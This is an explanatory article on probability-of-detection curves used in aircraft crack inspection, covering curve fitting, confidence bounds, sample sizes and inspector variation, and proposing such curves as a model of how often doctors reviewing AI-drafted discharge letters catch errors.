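# Probability-of-detection curves as models of how often reviewers catch AI errors

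## What is a probability-of-detection curve, and why might it describe people checking AI output?

A probability-of-detection (POD) curve shows the share of flaws that an inspection finds at each flaw size. Engineers use these curves in nondestructive inspection (also called nondestructive evaluation, or NDE), which looks for cracks and other flaws without making the part unfit for use. The curves were developed largely for military aircraft, where the length of crack an inspector might miss helps determine how long an aircraft can safely fly before its next inspection. A POD curve might also describe people checking AI output, because they too search material that may be mostly sound for errors that matter, and can miss some.

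Liquid penetrant inspection is one of the simpler methods. To check a turbine blade from a jet engine, an inspector cleans it and coats it with dye, which seeps into any crack that reaches the surface. The inspector wipes off the excess, applies a powder that draws the trapped dye back out, and looks for a coloured line. A blade with no line goes back into the engine. Long cracks usually leave clearer marks than short ones, and a scratch or a smear of leftover dye can look like a crack. Other methods use ultrasound, X-rays, magnetism or electrical currents.

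### Designing for the crack that inspectors miss

Under damage-tolerant design, engineers assume that every critical location in a structure already contains a flaw, and they require the structure to survive until the next inspection as that flaw grows. *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization* (Berens and Hovey, 1981) describes how the US Air Force applied this idea. Engineers first determine the length of the largest crack that could be present. They then predict how it will grow in the expected conditions of use, and calculate how long the structure will stay safe as it loses strength. They schedule the next inspection at half the flight time the crack would need to reach its critical size. After that inspection, they repeat the calculation, starting from the length of the longest crack the inspection could have missed.

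That length affects how soon the next inspection is due. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1 mm crack in a wing fitting takes 6,000 flight hours to reach critical size and a 3 mm crack takes 2,000. The next inspection is due after 3,000 hours if the longest crack inspectors could miss is 1 mm, but after 1,000 hours if it is 3 mm. If they missed a 3 mm crack and the operator waited 3,000 hours, the fitting could break 1,000 hours before the next inspection.

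This calculation concerns the largest crack that inspectors might miss, so the smallest one they have ever found plays no part in it. In *Flaw Detection Reliability Assessment and Analysis*, Rummel and Rathke explain that people focus on the smallest flaw detected when choosing an inspection method, but on the largest flaw missed when measuring its reliability. The US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) likewise defines the purpose of a reliability test as finding the largest crack that a system can miss. A method that once found a 0.2 mm crack may still have missed several cracks ten times as long because they lay at a bad angle or the inspector was tired.

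The Air Force adopted damage tolerance after an F-111 crashed on 22 December 1969. The aircraft, which had flown for about 100 hours, lost its left wing while pulling up from a rocket-firing pass over a Nevada range, and both men aboard died. Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, recounts that the design had passed a fatigue test of 16,000 simulated flight hours, but this aircraft had a manufacturing crack in a steel fitting at the wing pivot. The manufacturer had inspected with three methods, and all three missed the crack. The magnetic field was too weak at the flaw because of the part's size and shape, and the ultrasonic method could not detect a crack at that angle. X-rays probably failed because the crack was tight and badly oriented.

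To get the fleet flying again, the Air Force loaded each aircraft to its design limit at −40 °C. Cold steel is more brittle and breaks at a smaller crack size, so an aircraft that survived could not contain a crack of that size or larger. The test therefore set an upper limit on the size of any remaining crack without relying on anyone to find it. Damage tolerance entered the Air Force's structural rules in September 1972, and detailed requirements followed in July 1974, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, part of an online design handbook. Most parts never undergo a cold proof test, and ordinary inspection gives no such firm limit, so engineers describe inspection by its probability of detecting a crack.

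### What the curve records

The POD at a given size is the proportion of all cracks of that size that the inspection finds. AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* adds that representative inspectors must inspect the relevant population of parts in a defined environment. A curve from the best inspector working in a quiet laboratory describes only that inspector's performance in that laboratory.

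In a made-up example for the turbine blades, inspectors find 5% of cracks that are 0.5 mm long, 50% of those that are 1.5 mm and 95% of those that are 4 mm. A smooth curve through these points looks like a stretched S. It is almost flat near 0%, where cracks are too short to leave a visible line, rises steeply in the middle, where a slightly longer crack is much more likely to be found, and flattens again near 100%. A perfect inspection would produce a vertical step instead, because inspectors would flag every dangerous crack and no harmless ones.

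The 50% at 1.5 mm is an average over cracks of that size, and individual cracks may have very different chances of being found. Nearly every inspector may see a crack in the open, while hardly anyone sees one in a tight corner. Detection also depends on the crack's orientation and shape, the material, and the inspector's skill and attitude. A curve drawn against size alone leaves out these factors, and AFGROW attributes the uncertainty that POD expresses to their omission.

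Inspecting a possible flaw site has four possible outcomes. The inspector can report a flaw that is present (a hit), fail to report one that is present (a miss), report a flaw where there is none (a false call, or false alarm), or correctly pass a sound part. POD is the number of hits divided by the number of flawed parts, and the false-call rate is the number of false calls divided by the number of sound parts. If an inspector examines 40 cracked blades and 160 sound ones, and rejects 30 of the cracked blades and 8 of the sound ones, the POD for that set of cracks is 75% and the false-call rate is 5%.

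Both the detection rate and the false-call rate are necessary, since an inspector who rejects every blade will find every crack. Berens and Hovey left false calls out of their study because they considered a missed crack the greater danger to a structure. That is reasonable when safety is the only concern, but less so when someone has to pay for unnecessary repairs or when inspectors start to ignore their own warnings.

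Ordinary inspection records cannot supply a POD curve. ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* describes a NASA dataset of 33,630 bolt-hole inspections over three years, in which inspectors reported six crack-like indications. The dataset does not show how many cracks they missed, because a missed crack goes unnoticed until something breaks. Engineers therefore give inspectors specimens with cracks of known size, record the results and fit a curve to them.

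### From dose-response tests to a military handbook

The statistics behind the POD curve are older than their use on aircraft. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, trace the curve to 1950s methods for biological tests, which related the dose of a substance to the response it produced. In a POD curve, crack length replaces dose and detection replaces response.

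Work on the reliability of aircraft inspection began in the late 1960s. The simplest experiment tests cracks of one length and yields a single detection percentage. Rummel and Rathke credit Rummel and colleagues with introducing the plot of detection against flaw size in 1971, though the NASA report they cite appeared in 1974. From 1974 to 1978, Lockheed ran a large programme for the Air Force nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel", as Singh (2014) notes in *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift*. Berens and Hovey then used data from that programme to simulate inspection experiments and compare ways of analysing them. Their statistical framework allowed cracks of the same length to have different chances of detection.

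In the mid-1980s, a working group drafted the handbook that became MIL-HDBK-1823. The group included the Air Force, the University of Dayton Research Institute and the engine makers General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Garrett. Charles Annis, the handbook's main author, writes in Statistical Engineering's history *mh1823 Algorithms* that the draft became the working standard around the world long before the Air Force published it in April 1999. He began an update in 2006 and finished it in February 2007, and the Air Force released it as MIL-HDBK-1823A on 7 April 2009.

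The 2009 text is still current. Intertek Inform lists a notice of validation from January 2014, and standards.ie's *MIL-HDBK-1823 Revision A Notice 2* (2018) records a second, dated 13 November 2018. Such notices confirm a document without rewriting it. EverySpec's catalogue page, *MIL-HDBK-1823, Department of Defense Handbook* (1999), lists the handbook as active and shows nothing later. The handbook is guidance that contractors are not required to follow.

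### Putting a reviewer in the inspector's place

People have been part of these measurements from the start. The Department of Defense notes that in many applications the human inspector is the most significant variable. NTIAC's *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2001) traces the theory behind the trade-off between misses and false calls to wartime work on how well radar operators detected aircraft. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) estimated a curve from five people who looked for cracks in simulated X-ray images of a weld. Their task was somewhat like reading a text on a screen and deciding whether it contains an error.

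An AI system might draft a hospital's discharge letters, listing each patient's diagnoses, treatment and medicines. A hospital doctor would compare each draft with the patient's record, correct it and sign it, and the family doctor would then rely on it. One draft might give a dose of 50 mg a day when the record gives 5 mg. The hospital doctor is the reviewer, the person who checks AI output before anyone uses it. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of the drafts' errors that the reviewer identifies.

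The proposal is to treat this doctor as engineers treat an inspector. This requires specifying the kind of output, the population of reviewers and their working conditions, and choosing a measurable property of an error, *x*. The reviewer curve, POD(*x*), is the proportion of errors with value *x* that those reviewers catch. The curve is useful only if it rises regularly with *x* and if measurements on known errors predict how often reviewers catch unknown ones.

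| In the inspection of parts | In the review of AI output | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Reviewer | The doctor who signs the letter |
| Crack | Error in the output | A wrong dose in the draft |
| Crack size | A measurable property of the error | Perhaps how far the written dose is from the right one |
| Hit | The reviewer identifies the error | The doctor corrects 50 mg to 5 mg |
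| Miss | The error passes review | The letter goes out with 50 mg |
| False call | The reviewer objects to correct output | The doctor "corrects" a dose that was right |

The handbook allows properties other than size and gives chemical composition as an example. The property must have an explicit definition and an unambiguous measurement, and flaws with similar values must produce similar responses from the inspection. Corrosion is a hard case because two patches with the same area can produce different responses. Among AI errors, a wrong dose has a number attached to it, but a missing allergy or a sentence that makes a prognosis sound better than it is has no obvious number and is more like corrosion.

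A POD curve would be more informative than the cruder descriptions of review it would replace. A risk assessment that counts every letter as safe once a doctor has signed it assumes a POD of 100% for every kind of error. A measured average catch rate is much better, but it depends on both the reviewer's skill and which errors were in the test.

Suppose the hospital tests its doctors by planting 100 errors in drafts. Eighty are tenfold dose errors, of which the doctors catch 95%, and twenty are doses wrong by a fifth, of which they catch 20%. They catch 76 of the large errors and 4 of the small ones, or 80% overall. Now suppose the AI system's real errors come in the opposite proportions, with 20 large errors and 80 small ones in every hundred. The same doctors, reading just as carefully, catch 19 of the large errors and 16 of the small ones, or 35% overall. The hospital would have believed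 from its test that 20% of the AI system's errors got through, when 65% did.

In symbols, the average catch rate is

catch rate = ∫ POD(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*,

where *f*(*x*) describes how the errors are distributed over the values of *x*. Bismut and Straub make the same point about inspection: a detection rate for flaws lumped into one category is strictly valid only for the mix of flaws in the experiment that produced it. With the curve in hand, the hospital could put in a new *f*(*x*) each time the AI system changed and work out a new average without repeating the test, provided that the doctors' chance of catching an error of given *x* had stayed the same.

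The proposal borrows only the curve from damage tolerance. A wrong dose in a signed letter does not grow at a predictable rate towards a critical size, and there may be no second inspection before it does harm. There is also less justification for the curve itself here. In ultrasonic and eddy-current inspection, as Xia and colleagues point out, the signal is roughly related to the size of the flaw, so there is a physical reason for larger flaws to be easier to find. Nothing similar guarantees that a doctor will notice a larger dose error more easily. For example, writing 50 mg instead of 5 mg makes the dose ten times too large but adds only one zero to the text.

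## How is a detection curve estimated from inspection results?

How engineers fit a POD curve depends on what the inspection records. Some inspections record only whether each flaw was found, which gives hit/miss data. Others record the strength of an instrument's signal at each flaw, which gives signal-response data. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* lists visual and fluorescent-penetrant inspection as typical sources of hit/miss data. Automated eddy-current systems, which induce electrical currents in the metal and measure how a crack disturbs them, typically produce signal-response data. A doctor checking an AI-drafted discharge letter either corrects an error or leaves it, so reviewers' results are closer to hit/miss data.

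### Specimens and blind inspection

A hit/miss test needs cracks of known size, and engineers usually have to grow them. In the method the Department of Defense describes, a technician cuts a small starter notch into a metal specimen with an electrical discharge. A machine then loads and unloads the specimen, typically 10,000 to 50,000 times, until a crack of the right length grows from the notch. A machinist removes the notch but leaves the crack, and the technician measures the crack's length to within 0.001 inch (0.025 mm).

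Small details of specimen preparation can make the test too hard or too easy. The final machining may smear metal over the mouth of a crack, which keeps dye out. Some engineers load the specimen again to reopen the crack. But if real inspections take place right after machining, reopened cracks will make the inspectors look better than they are.

The inspectors then examine the specimens without knowing which ones contain cracks. They work in their usual place and follow their usual procedure, with no special tuning to raise the score. The Department of Defense calls for several inspectors, drawn at random from those eligible to do the job. The specimens must also be unfamiliar, because an inspector who remembers a crack's location doesn't have to search for it.

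For each crack *i*, the engineers record its size, *a*ᵢ, and the inspection result, *Z*ᵢ, which is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. One inspector checking 60 cracks produces 60 such pairs, for example (1.2 mm, 0).

### Fitting a curve to hits and misses

Engineers at first sorted the cracks into size ranges and calculated the percentage found in each. As the Department of Defense explains, a narrow range holds too few cracks for a reliable percentage, while a wide range lumps very different sizes together. Researchers gave up the approach after the 1970s because it required too many specimens. Analysts now assume a general shape for the curve, so that every crack helps to locate the whole of it. The usual shape is

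POD(*a*) = *F*((*x* − μ)/σ).

Here *a* is the flaw size, and *x* is either *a* or its natural logarithm, ln *a*. The function *F* is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1. POD is 50% when *x* equals μ, so changing μ moves the curve left or right. A smaller σ makes the curve steeper. Statisticians often use μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of a distribution, but here they do not describe how crack sizes are distributed.

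In a logit model, *F*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The same model is easier to work with in the form

ln[POD/(1 − POD)] = (*x* − μ)/σ.

The fraction in the square brackets is the odds of detection, so a POD of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line as *x* increases, with a slope of 1/σ.

A probit model uses the cumulative normal distribution for *F* instead. AFGROW's *POD Analysis* puts the largest gap between the logit and probit curves at about 0.02, which is less than the variation between repeated experiments, so the choice makes little difference. Annis and Gandossi (2012), in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*, prefer the logit because a probit fit reacts too strongly to unexpected results near the ends of the curve.

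Suppose a logit curve in ln *a* has a slope of 4 and reaches 50% at 1 mm. The size with 50% POD is called a50, so a50 is 1 mm. Since ln 1 = 0, μ is 0, and σ is 1/4. The curve is then

ln[POD/(1 − POD)] = 4 ln *a*.

The crack size with a 90% POD, a90, is the size at which the odds of detection are 9 to 1. Since ln 9 is 2.197, ln a90 = 2.197/4 = 0.549, so a90 is about 1.73 mm. On the same curve, inspectors find 6% of 0.5 mm cracks, 94% of 2 mm cracks and 99% of 3.15 mm cracks. If the slope were 2 instead of 4, a50 would still be 1 mm but a90 would be 3 mm.

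In a real test, nobody knows μ and σ beforehand. Analysts choose the values that make the observed hits and misses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Under any candidate curve, the probability of a hit on crack *i* is POD(*a*ᵢ) and the probability of a miss is 1 − POD(*a*ᵢ). The likelihood of the curve is the product of these probabilities over all the cracks:

*L*(μ, σ) = ∏ POD(*a*ᵢ)^*Z*ᵢ × [1 − POD(*a*ᵢ)]^(1 − *Z*ᵢ).

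The exponents only select which factor applies. When *Z*ᵢ is 1, the second factor equals 1, and when *Z*ᵢ is 0, the first factor equals 1.

The table shows this calculation for four made-up results and three candidate curves. Each entry is the probability of the result the inspector got.

| Crack | Result | a50 = 1 mm, slope 4 | a50 = 1 mm, slope 2 | a50 = 2 mm, slope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | Miss | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
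| 0.8 mm | Hit | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.025 |
| 1.2 mm | Miss | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 2.0 mm | Hit | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood (product) | | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.011 |

The curve with an a50 of 2 mm fits worst, mainly because it makes the hit at 0.8 mm very improbable. The flatter of the two curves with an a50 of 1 mm fits slightly better, because the inspector found a 0.8 mm crack and missed a 1.2 mm one, which is less surprising if POD rises slowly. Software repeats this comparison, adjusting μ and σ until no further change raises the likelihood.

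The calculation depends on some overlap between the sizes of the cracks found and the sizes of those missed. If the inspector had found every crack above 1 mm and missed every crack below it, a steeper curve would always fit better, so the software would never settle on a slope. AFGROW warns of this problem and of erratic results that produce a curve on which larger cracks are harder to find. In that case, either the cracks were the wrong sizes or the inspection was not under proper control.

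### From a90 to a90/95

An a90 of 1.73 mm would be an estimate from one set of cracks, and another set would give a different estimate. The Department of Defense points out that the estimate is smaller than the true a90 about half the time. In those cases, an engineer who took it as the longest crack likely to be missed would be too optimistic.

To guard against underestimating a90, engineers use a90/95, the upper 95% confidence bound on a90. If they repeated the experiment many times, the bound would lie above the true a90 in 95% of them. AFGROW calls a90/95 the de facto standard for describing an inspection in one number. Damage-tolerance engineers can use it as the starting crack length when they calculate the next inspection date.

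To find a90/95 on a graph, analysts draw a lower confidence curve beneath the fitted one. A horizontal line at 90% POD crosses the fitted curve at a90 and the lower curve at a90/95, which is further to the right because it is a larger crack size.

The gap between the two depends heavily on the number of cracks. Annis and Gandossi chose a true curve with an a90 of 0.264, in arbitrary units, and calculated the bound that a typical test of it would give. Their result holds for any logit curve after rescaling, so it also applies to the 1.73 mm example if the cracks are spread in the same way.

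| Cracks in the test | a90/95 in the study (true a90 = 0.264) | a90/95 for the example curve (true a90 = 1.73 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.350 | 3.7 mm |
| 60 | 0.314 | 2.7 mm |
| 120 | 0.295 | 2.3 mm |

The inspectors are equally good in all three rows. The bound is higher after a small test because the engineers know less about how good the inspectors are. In thousands of simulated experiments, the bound exceeded the true a90 about 96% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

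Analysts calculate the bound in one of two ways. With the Wald method, they treat the estimates of μ and σ as normally distributed around the true values and add a multiple of the standard error. This is quick, but it assumes that plausible values spread evenly on both sides of the estimate, which they do not in a small hit/miss test. With the likelihood-ratio method, analysts keep every pair of μ and σ whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum, using a chi-square distribution to set the cutoff. Each pair gives a curve, and the outer edge of all these curves is the bound. The Department of Defense notes that likelihood-ratio bounds come closer to the stated 95% confidence level for hit/miss data, while the difference is negligible for signal-response data.

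The bound also depends on whether *x* is *a* or ln *a*. In one of the Department of Defense's worked examples, a90/95 is 0.197 inch with *a* and 0.211 inch with ln *a*. Analysts should use whichever fits the data better. The Department cautions them against trying different settings until they get the smallest a90/95.

Inspectors can miss cracks larger than a90/95, even when its value is correct. On the example curve, they still miss one in a hundred cracks that are 3.15 mm long. Inspections with the same a90 can also differ in important ways. Annis and Gandossi compare two such inspections, one with an a50 of 0.2 and the other with an a50 of 0.05. The one with the smaller a50 finds more of the small, harmless cracks but fewer of those larger than a90, and they judge it the worse inspection.

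### Using the strength of the signal

When an instrument records a signal at each flaw, analysts can work from its strength, written *â* ("a-hat"), instead of from hits and misses. They plot signal against size and fit a line, usually after taking logarithms of both:

ln *â* = β₀ + β₁ ln *a* + δ.

The intercept β₀ and the slope β₁ describe the typical signal from a crack of size *a*. The last term, δ, is the variation in signal among cracks of the same size. Analysts assume δ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

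They then choose a decision threshold, *t*, and count any signal above it as a detection. The POD at size *a* is the proportion of cracks of that size whose signal exceeds *t*. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, this works out as

POD(*a*) = Φ((ln *a* − μ)/σ), where μ = (ln *t* − β₀)/β₁ and σ = τ/β₁.

This is a probit curve in ln *a*, but here its shape follows from the line and the scatter, and analysts can check both against the data.

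In a made-up example, suppose a 1 mm crack typically gives a signal of 200 units, β₁ is 1.5 and τ is 0.3. With the threshold at 200, a50 is 1 mm, σ is 0.2 and a90 is about 1.29 mm. Raising the threshold to 300 increases a90 to about 1.69 mm but reduces false calls. If signals from sound metal have a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, about 2.3% of them exceed 200, but only about 3 in 100,000 exceed 300. Once engineers have the signals, they can work out this trade-off for any threshold without reinspecting the parts.

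Signal-response analysis needs fewer flaws than hit/miss analysis because each signal carries more information than a hit or a miss. A crack so large that everyone finds it adds almost nothing to a hit/miss analysis, but its signal still helps to estimate the line. In an example from AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements* with a threshold of 1,000 counts, only cracks about 0.15 to 0.25 mm deep would have been very informative in a hit/miss analysis, whereas nearly all the recorded signals contributed fully to the signal-response analysis. When a signal is too weak to stand out from the noise or too strong for the instrument to record, analysts know only that it lies beyond a limit, but they can still use that information through censored regression.

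This extra information is reliable only if the typical signal follows a straight line and the scatter around it is normally distributed and equally wide at all sizes. The Department of Defense adds that the observations must be uncorrelated. Analysts can plot the data to look for a bend or for scatter that widens with size. If they find either, they may need to change the scale of one axis or drop part of the size range.

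Signal-response analysis also leaves out the inspector's judgement. How an inspector holds the probe can affect the signal, and this variation becomes part of the scatter if several inspectors take part. But the analysis treats the inspector's decision as a simple comparison between the signal and a threshold. If an inspector blames a strong signal from a crack on a scratch, or looks away as the signal appears, the inspector misses the crack but the calculation counts it as found. This matters less for an automated system that applies the threshold itself. For a doctor reading discharge letters, judgement is most of the task, and no instrument measures how noticeable a wrong dose was to the doctor.

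### Testing a single size: 29 out of 29

Some engineers skip the curve and test only whether an inspection is good enough at one crack size. They give the inspector 29 different cracks of that size, and the inspection passes if the inspector finds them all. NASA has used this approach to qualify its vendors' inspections, according to AFGROW.

Twenty-nine is the smallest number of cracks for which finding every one shows with 95% confidence that POD is above 90%. That confidence requires an inspection with a POD of 90% or less to pass less than 5% of the time. If the true POD were exactly 90%, the chance of finding all 29 cracks would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, and a lower POD would make it smaller. With 28 cracks, the chance at a POD of 90% would be 0.9²⁸, or about 0.052, which is slightly too high.

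With one miss, the test requires 46 cracks, of which the inspector must find 45. With two misses it requires 61 cracks, and with five it requires 103. AFGROW notes that engineers who planned for 29 cracks and see one miss will need at least 17 more, which they may not have. Adding cracks only after a miss also weakens the test, because it gives the inspection a second chance to pass. If the true POD is exactly 90%, an inspection passes this two-stage test about 7% of the time.

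The test needs about half as many cracks as a hit/miss curve, but it doesn't measure POD at other crack sizes or how steeply POD rises with size. It also doesn't separate good inspections from excellent ones. An inspection with a true POD of 97.6% passes only about half the time, and one with a true POD of 99.5% fails about once in seven attempts. Even an inspector who would never miss a crack of that size can claim only "at least 90%, with 95% confidence". If all the specimens are cracked, an inspector who rejects everything also passes.

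Engineers cannot enlarge the sample by inspecting the same cracks again, because a crack that is hard to see the first time will probably be hard to see the second time. Inspecting 29 cracks twice therefore does not provide 58 independent trials. The Department of Defense compares this with estimating the share of red apples in a barrel. If five people agree that one apple is red, they learn something about their eyesight, but their agreement does not improve the estimate.

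### How many flaws, and of what sizes?

The Department of Defense recommends a minimum of 60 flawed sites for hit/miss data and 40 for signal-response data, and says that 120 sites make a hit/miss estimate significantly more precise. AFGROW sets a lower minimum of 30 for signal-response data but recommends using as many cracks as engineers can afford. In practice, the number depends more on the cost of making specimens than on the precision engineers want.

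According to AFGROW, the figure of 60 flaws came from subjective considerations, experience with real data and simulated experiments. Annis and Gandossi, who later set out to justify it, report that real tests with fewer than 60 flaws can produce curves that slope the wrong way, calculations that do not converge and bounds too wide to use. In their simulations with 31 cracks, the calculation failed on about 0.4% of the data sets. They had centred the crack sizes exactly on the true a50, which made failure less likely. Engineers running a real test do not know the true a50, so they should expect more failures.

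The sizes of the cracks matter as well as their number. Detecting a huge crack or missing a tiny one is expected, so it barely affects the fit. AFGROW suggests that about 80% of the cracks should ideally lie between a10 and a90, the sizes with 10% and 90% POD, which are 0.58 and 1.73 mm on the example curve. Engineers run the test to find this range, so they have to guess it beforehand from earlier inspections.

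It is safer to choose a range of crack sizes that is too wide than one that is too narrow. In the study by Annis and Gandossi, the best spread for 60 cracks ran from a POD of about 3% to about 97% and gave the bound of 0.314 in the table above. Squeezing all 60 cracks into a narrow band around a50 raised the bound to 0.386, while spreading them almost twice as widely as the best range raised it only to 0.317. The most damaging choice was to place nearly all the cracks below a50, which gave a bound of 0.392 because almost none of them provided information about how the inspection performed near a90.

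In the 1980s, engineers spaced crack sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gave them many small cracks and few large ones. The Department of Defense now recommends even spacing on an ordinary scale, which puts more cracks near a90 and so narrows the confidence bound there. It also warns against including too many very large cracks. Engineers often do this by accident because small cracks are hard to make and tend to come out larger than planned.

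### Measuring false calls

Analysts fit the curve to results from flawed sites alone, so engineers include sound sites to measure the false-call rate. The Department of Defense recommends at least three times as many sound sites as flawed ones, which means at least 180 sound sites for the minimum of 60 flawed ones. AFGROW's minimum for a hit/miss test is twice as many sound sites as flawed ones. One specimen can contain several sites, as long as finding a crack at one gives no clue about the others.

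The number of sound sites also limits how low a false-call rate engineers can demonstrate. The Department of Defense asks for at least 100 opportunities for a false call to support a rate below 1%, and at least 1,000 for a rate below 0.1%. If an inspector makes no false calls at 150 sound sites, the true rate may still be above zero. A true rate of 0.46% would produce that result half the time, and a rate of 2% would produce it about 5% of the time. For this result, the Department uses 0.46% as the estimate in risk calculations and 2% as the 95% upper bound.

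Engineers must also decide what counts as one opportunity for a false call. An engine disk might have 50 slots, and a single false call might be enough to scrap it. In that case, if inspectors make false calls at 1% of sound slots and the calls are independent, they will wrongly reject about 40% of sound disks, and the cost depends on this rate per disk.

With signal-response data, engineers record the signals from metal without flaws, called noise, and fit a distribution to them. The false-call rate is the proportion of that distribution above the threshold. A precise estimate requires many readings. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, analysts had only eight noise readings, which they had to infer from the crack data, so their estimate that 11% of the noise would exceed the threshold is imprecise.

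### The conditions for using the method

On the Statistical Engineering website, Charles Annis sets out four conditions for this kind of analysis:

1. The inspection must produce either a signal strength or a hit/miss result. Analysts have to convert images into one of these first.
2. The flaws must have a measurable property, such as size, and flaws with the same measure must produce the same response.
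3. The recorded sizes and responses must be correct. If the sizes are approximate, so are the results.
4. The curve must run from 0 for the smallest flaws to 1 for the largest. Background noise can keep the lower end above 0, and misses unrelated to size can keep the upper end below 1.

Annis warns that software may still produce an answer when the data break these rules, but the answer will be wrong.

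The standards organization ASTM International sets similar conditions in its current hit/miss procedure, *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (E2862, 2023), which is consistent with the handbook's method. The procedure applies when analysts can measure flaw size accurately and a model such as the logit describes the relationship between POD and size well. The results are valid only if the calculation converges and the curve adequately represents the data. ASTM also allows analysts to use more than one property of a flaw when they can justify it.

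Taken literally, the requirement that equal flaws produce equal responses would exclude most real cracks, because they differ in more than length. The Department of Defense therefore asks for specimens that represent the cracks inspectors will meet in service, so that the test includes the same variation. Analysts can also estimate the variation directly by adding random effects for inspectors and flaws, as Xia and colleagues did with their X-ray images.

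The size of a planted dose error in a discharge letter is easy to measure correctly, because the person who planted it knows both the right dose and the wrong one. It is harder to establish that two errors of the same measured size are about equally easy for a doctor to notice.

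## How much do inspectors and flaws of the same size differ?

In the 1970s, the Air Force's "Have Cracks, Will Travel" programme had many inspectors examine each crack. In one set of wing specimens, every crack was inspected 60 times, which gave a detection percentage for each. Berens and Hovey found many pairs of cracks in the programme's data that were nearly equal in length but had clearly different detection percentages.

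A POD curve averages over differences between inspectors and between flaws of the same size. The amount of variation determines how well the average predicts the chance of finding any one crack, and how much a second inspection helps.

### Five inspectors and 105 simulated cracks

Xia and colleagues used simulated X-ray images to measure how much inspectors differ and how much flaws of the same size differ. Making more than a hundred real cracks at random places in a weld would have been very expensive, so they generated 105 on a computer, with varied depths, widths, orientations and positions. Each image contained zero to three cracks.

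Five inspectors viewed the whole set twice, about a week apart, at the same computer and in a new random order each time, which gave 1,050 hit/miss results. Two of them were inexperienced and needed training in the viewing software and in what to look for. They did worse than the other three.

The researchers had to redo an early trial because of the display settings. The images had about 65,000 shades of grey, far more than a monitor can show, so someone had to choose which range to display. A range that suits the thick part of a weld can hide a crack in the thin part. Inspectors who chose their own settings missed far more cracks, so the researchers fixed the settings for everyone and left the early results out of the final data. The published estimates therefore exclude one source of variation that could matter where inspectors adjust their own screens.

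The analysis measures crack size by depth, because depth strongly affects how much a crack stands out in the image. But other properties also affect visibility. Tight cracks were harder to see at any thickness, and a shallow crack that was easy to see in thin metal could disappear in thick metal. The irregular surface of the weld also camouflaged some cracks. Turning a very tight crack a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can make an obvious mark vanish from the image, so that even the best inspector will miss it.

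### Splitting the variation into four parts

The model starts from the depth at which an inspector would just detect a crack on a particular viewing. For crack *i*, inspector *j* and viewing *k*, this threshold is

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + δⱼ + γᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ.

The inspector finds the crack if its actual depth, *x*ᵢ, is at least *Y*ᵢⱼₖ. The terms are:

- μ, the average threshold;
- τᵢ, the flaw effect, which is positive if the crack is harder to see than most cracks of its depth;
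- δⱼ, the inspector effect, which is positive if the inspector needs deeper cracks than most inspectors do;
- γᵢⱼ, the flaw-inspector effect, for a crack that gives one inspector unusual trouble;
- εᵢⱼₖ, the residual error, which changes from one viewing to the next even when the same inspector looks at the same crack.

Every term is in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Suppose μ is 33, a badly placed crack adds 10, a skilled inspector subtracts 3, the flaw-inspector effect is zero and a moment's inattention adds 1. The threshold is then 41 microns, so the inspector would find this crack if it were 45 microns deep and miss it if it were 40.

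Fitting a single inspection, as in the previous section, can't separate these sources of variation. The analysts could separate them here because every inspector examined every crack twice. They assumed that all four effects were normally distributed around zero and used a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with weak prior assumptions to give a range of plausible values for each quantity. They estimated μ at 33.4 microns. The table gives the standard deviation of each effect, with an interval that has a 95% probability of containing it under the model. The last column is calculated from these estimates, using the fact that the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent effects add up.

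| Source of variation | Standard deviation (microns) | 95% interval | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws of the same depth | 14.9 | 11.3 to 20.2 | 91% |
| Inspectors | 4.1 | 1.6 to 16.1 | 7% |
| Flaw-inspector combinations | 0.8 | 0.0 to 2.4 | 0.3% |
| Repeat viewings (residual) | 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.6 | 2% |

Differences between cracks account for most of the variation. The flaw-inspector effect is small, so the inspectors largely agreed on which cracks were hard. They still differed in skill, and Inspector 4, who had the poorest results, needed cracks about 6 microns deeper than Inspector 1 did. The interval for inspectors is very wide because five people provide little information about how much inspectors in general vary.

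### What an average of 90% can hide

The four effects combine into a total standard deviation of

√(14.85² + 4.12² + 0.78² + 2.09²) ≈ 15.6 microns.

The population POD curve, for a random crack and a random inspector, is therefore Φ((*x* − 33.4)/15.6). It reaches 90% at 33.4 + 1.28 × 15.6, or about 53 microns. For a crack of typical difficulty and a typical inspector, only the residual variation remains, so the curve reaches 90% at 33.4 + 1.28 × 2.1, or about 36 microns. These figures and the later calculations from this model use the median estimates and ignore their uncertainty.

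Most of the gap between 36 and 53 microns comes from differences between cracks of the same size. If all inspectors had exactly average skill, the population a90 would fall by less than 1 micron. Training that only brought the weaker inspectors up to the average would lower it only slightly more, while training that lowered everyone's threshold by 5 microns would lower a90 by the same amount.

The 90% at 53 microns also describes most individual cracks poorly. For about 84% of crack-inspector pairs at that depth, the inspector would find the crack more than 99 times in 100, and for about 5%, less than once in 100. The remaining 11% or so lie in between. Most of the missed cracks at this depth are ones that the same inspector would probably miss again.

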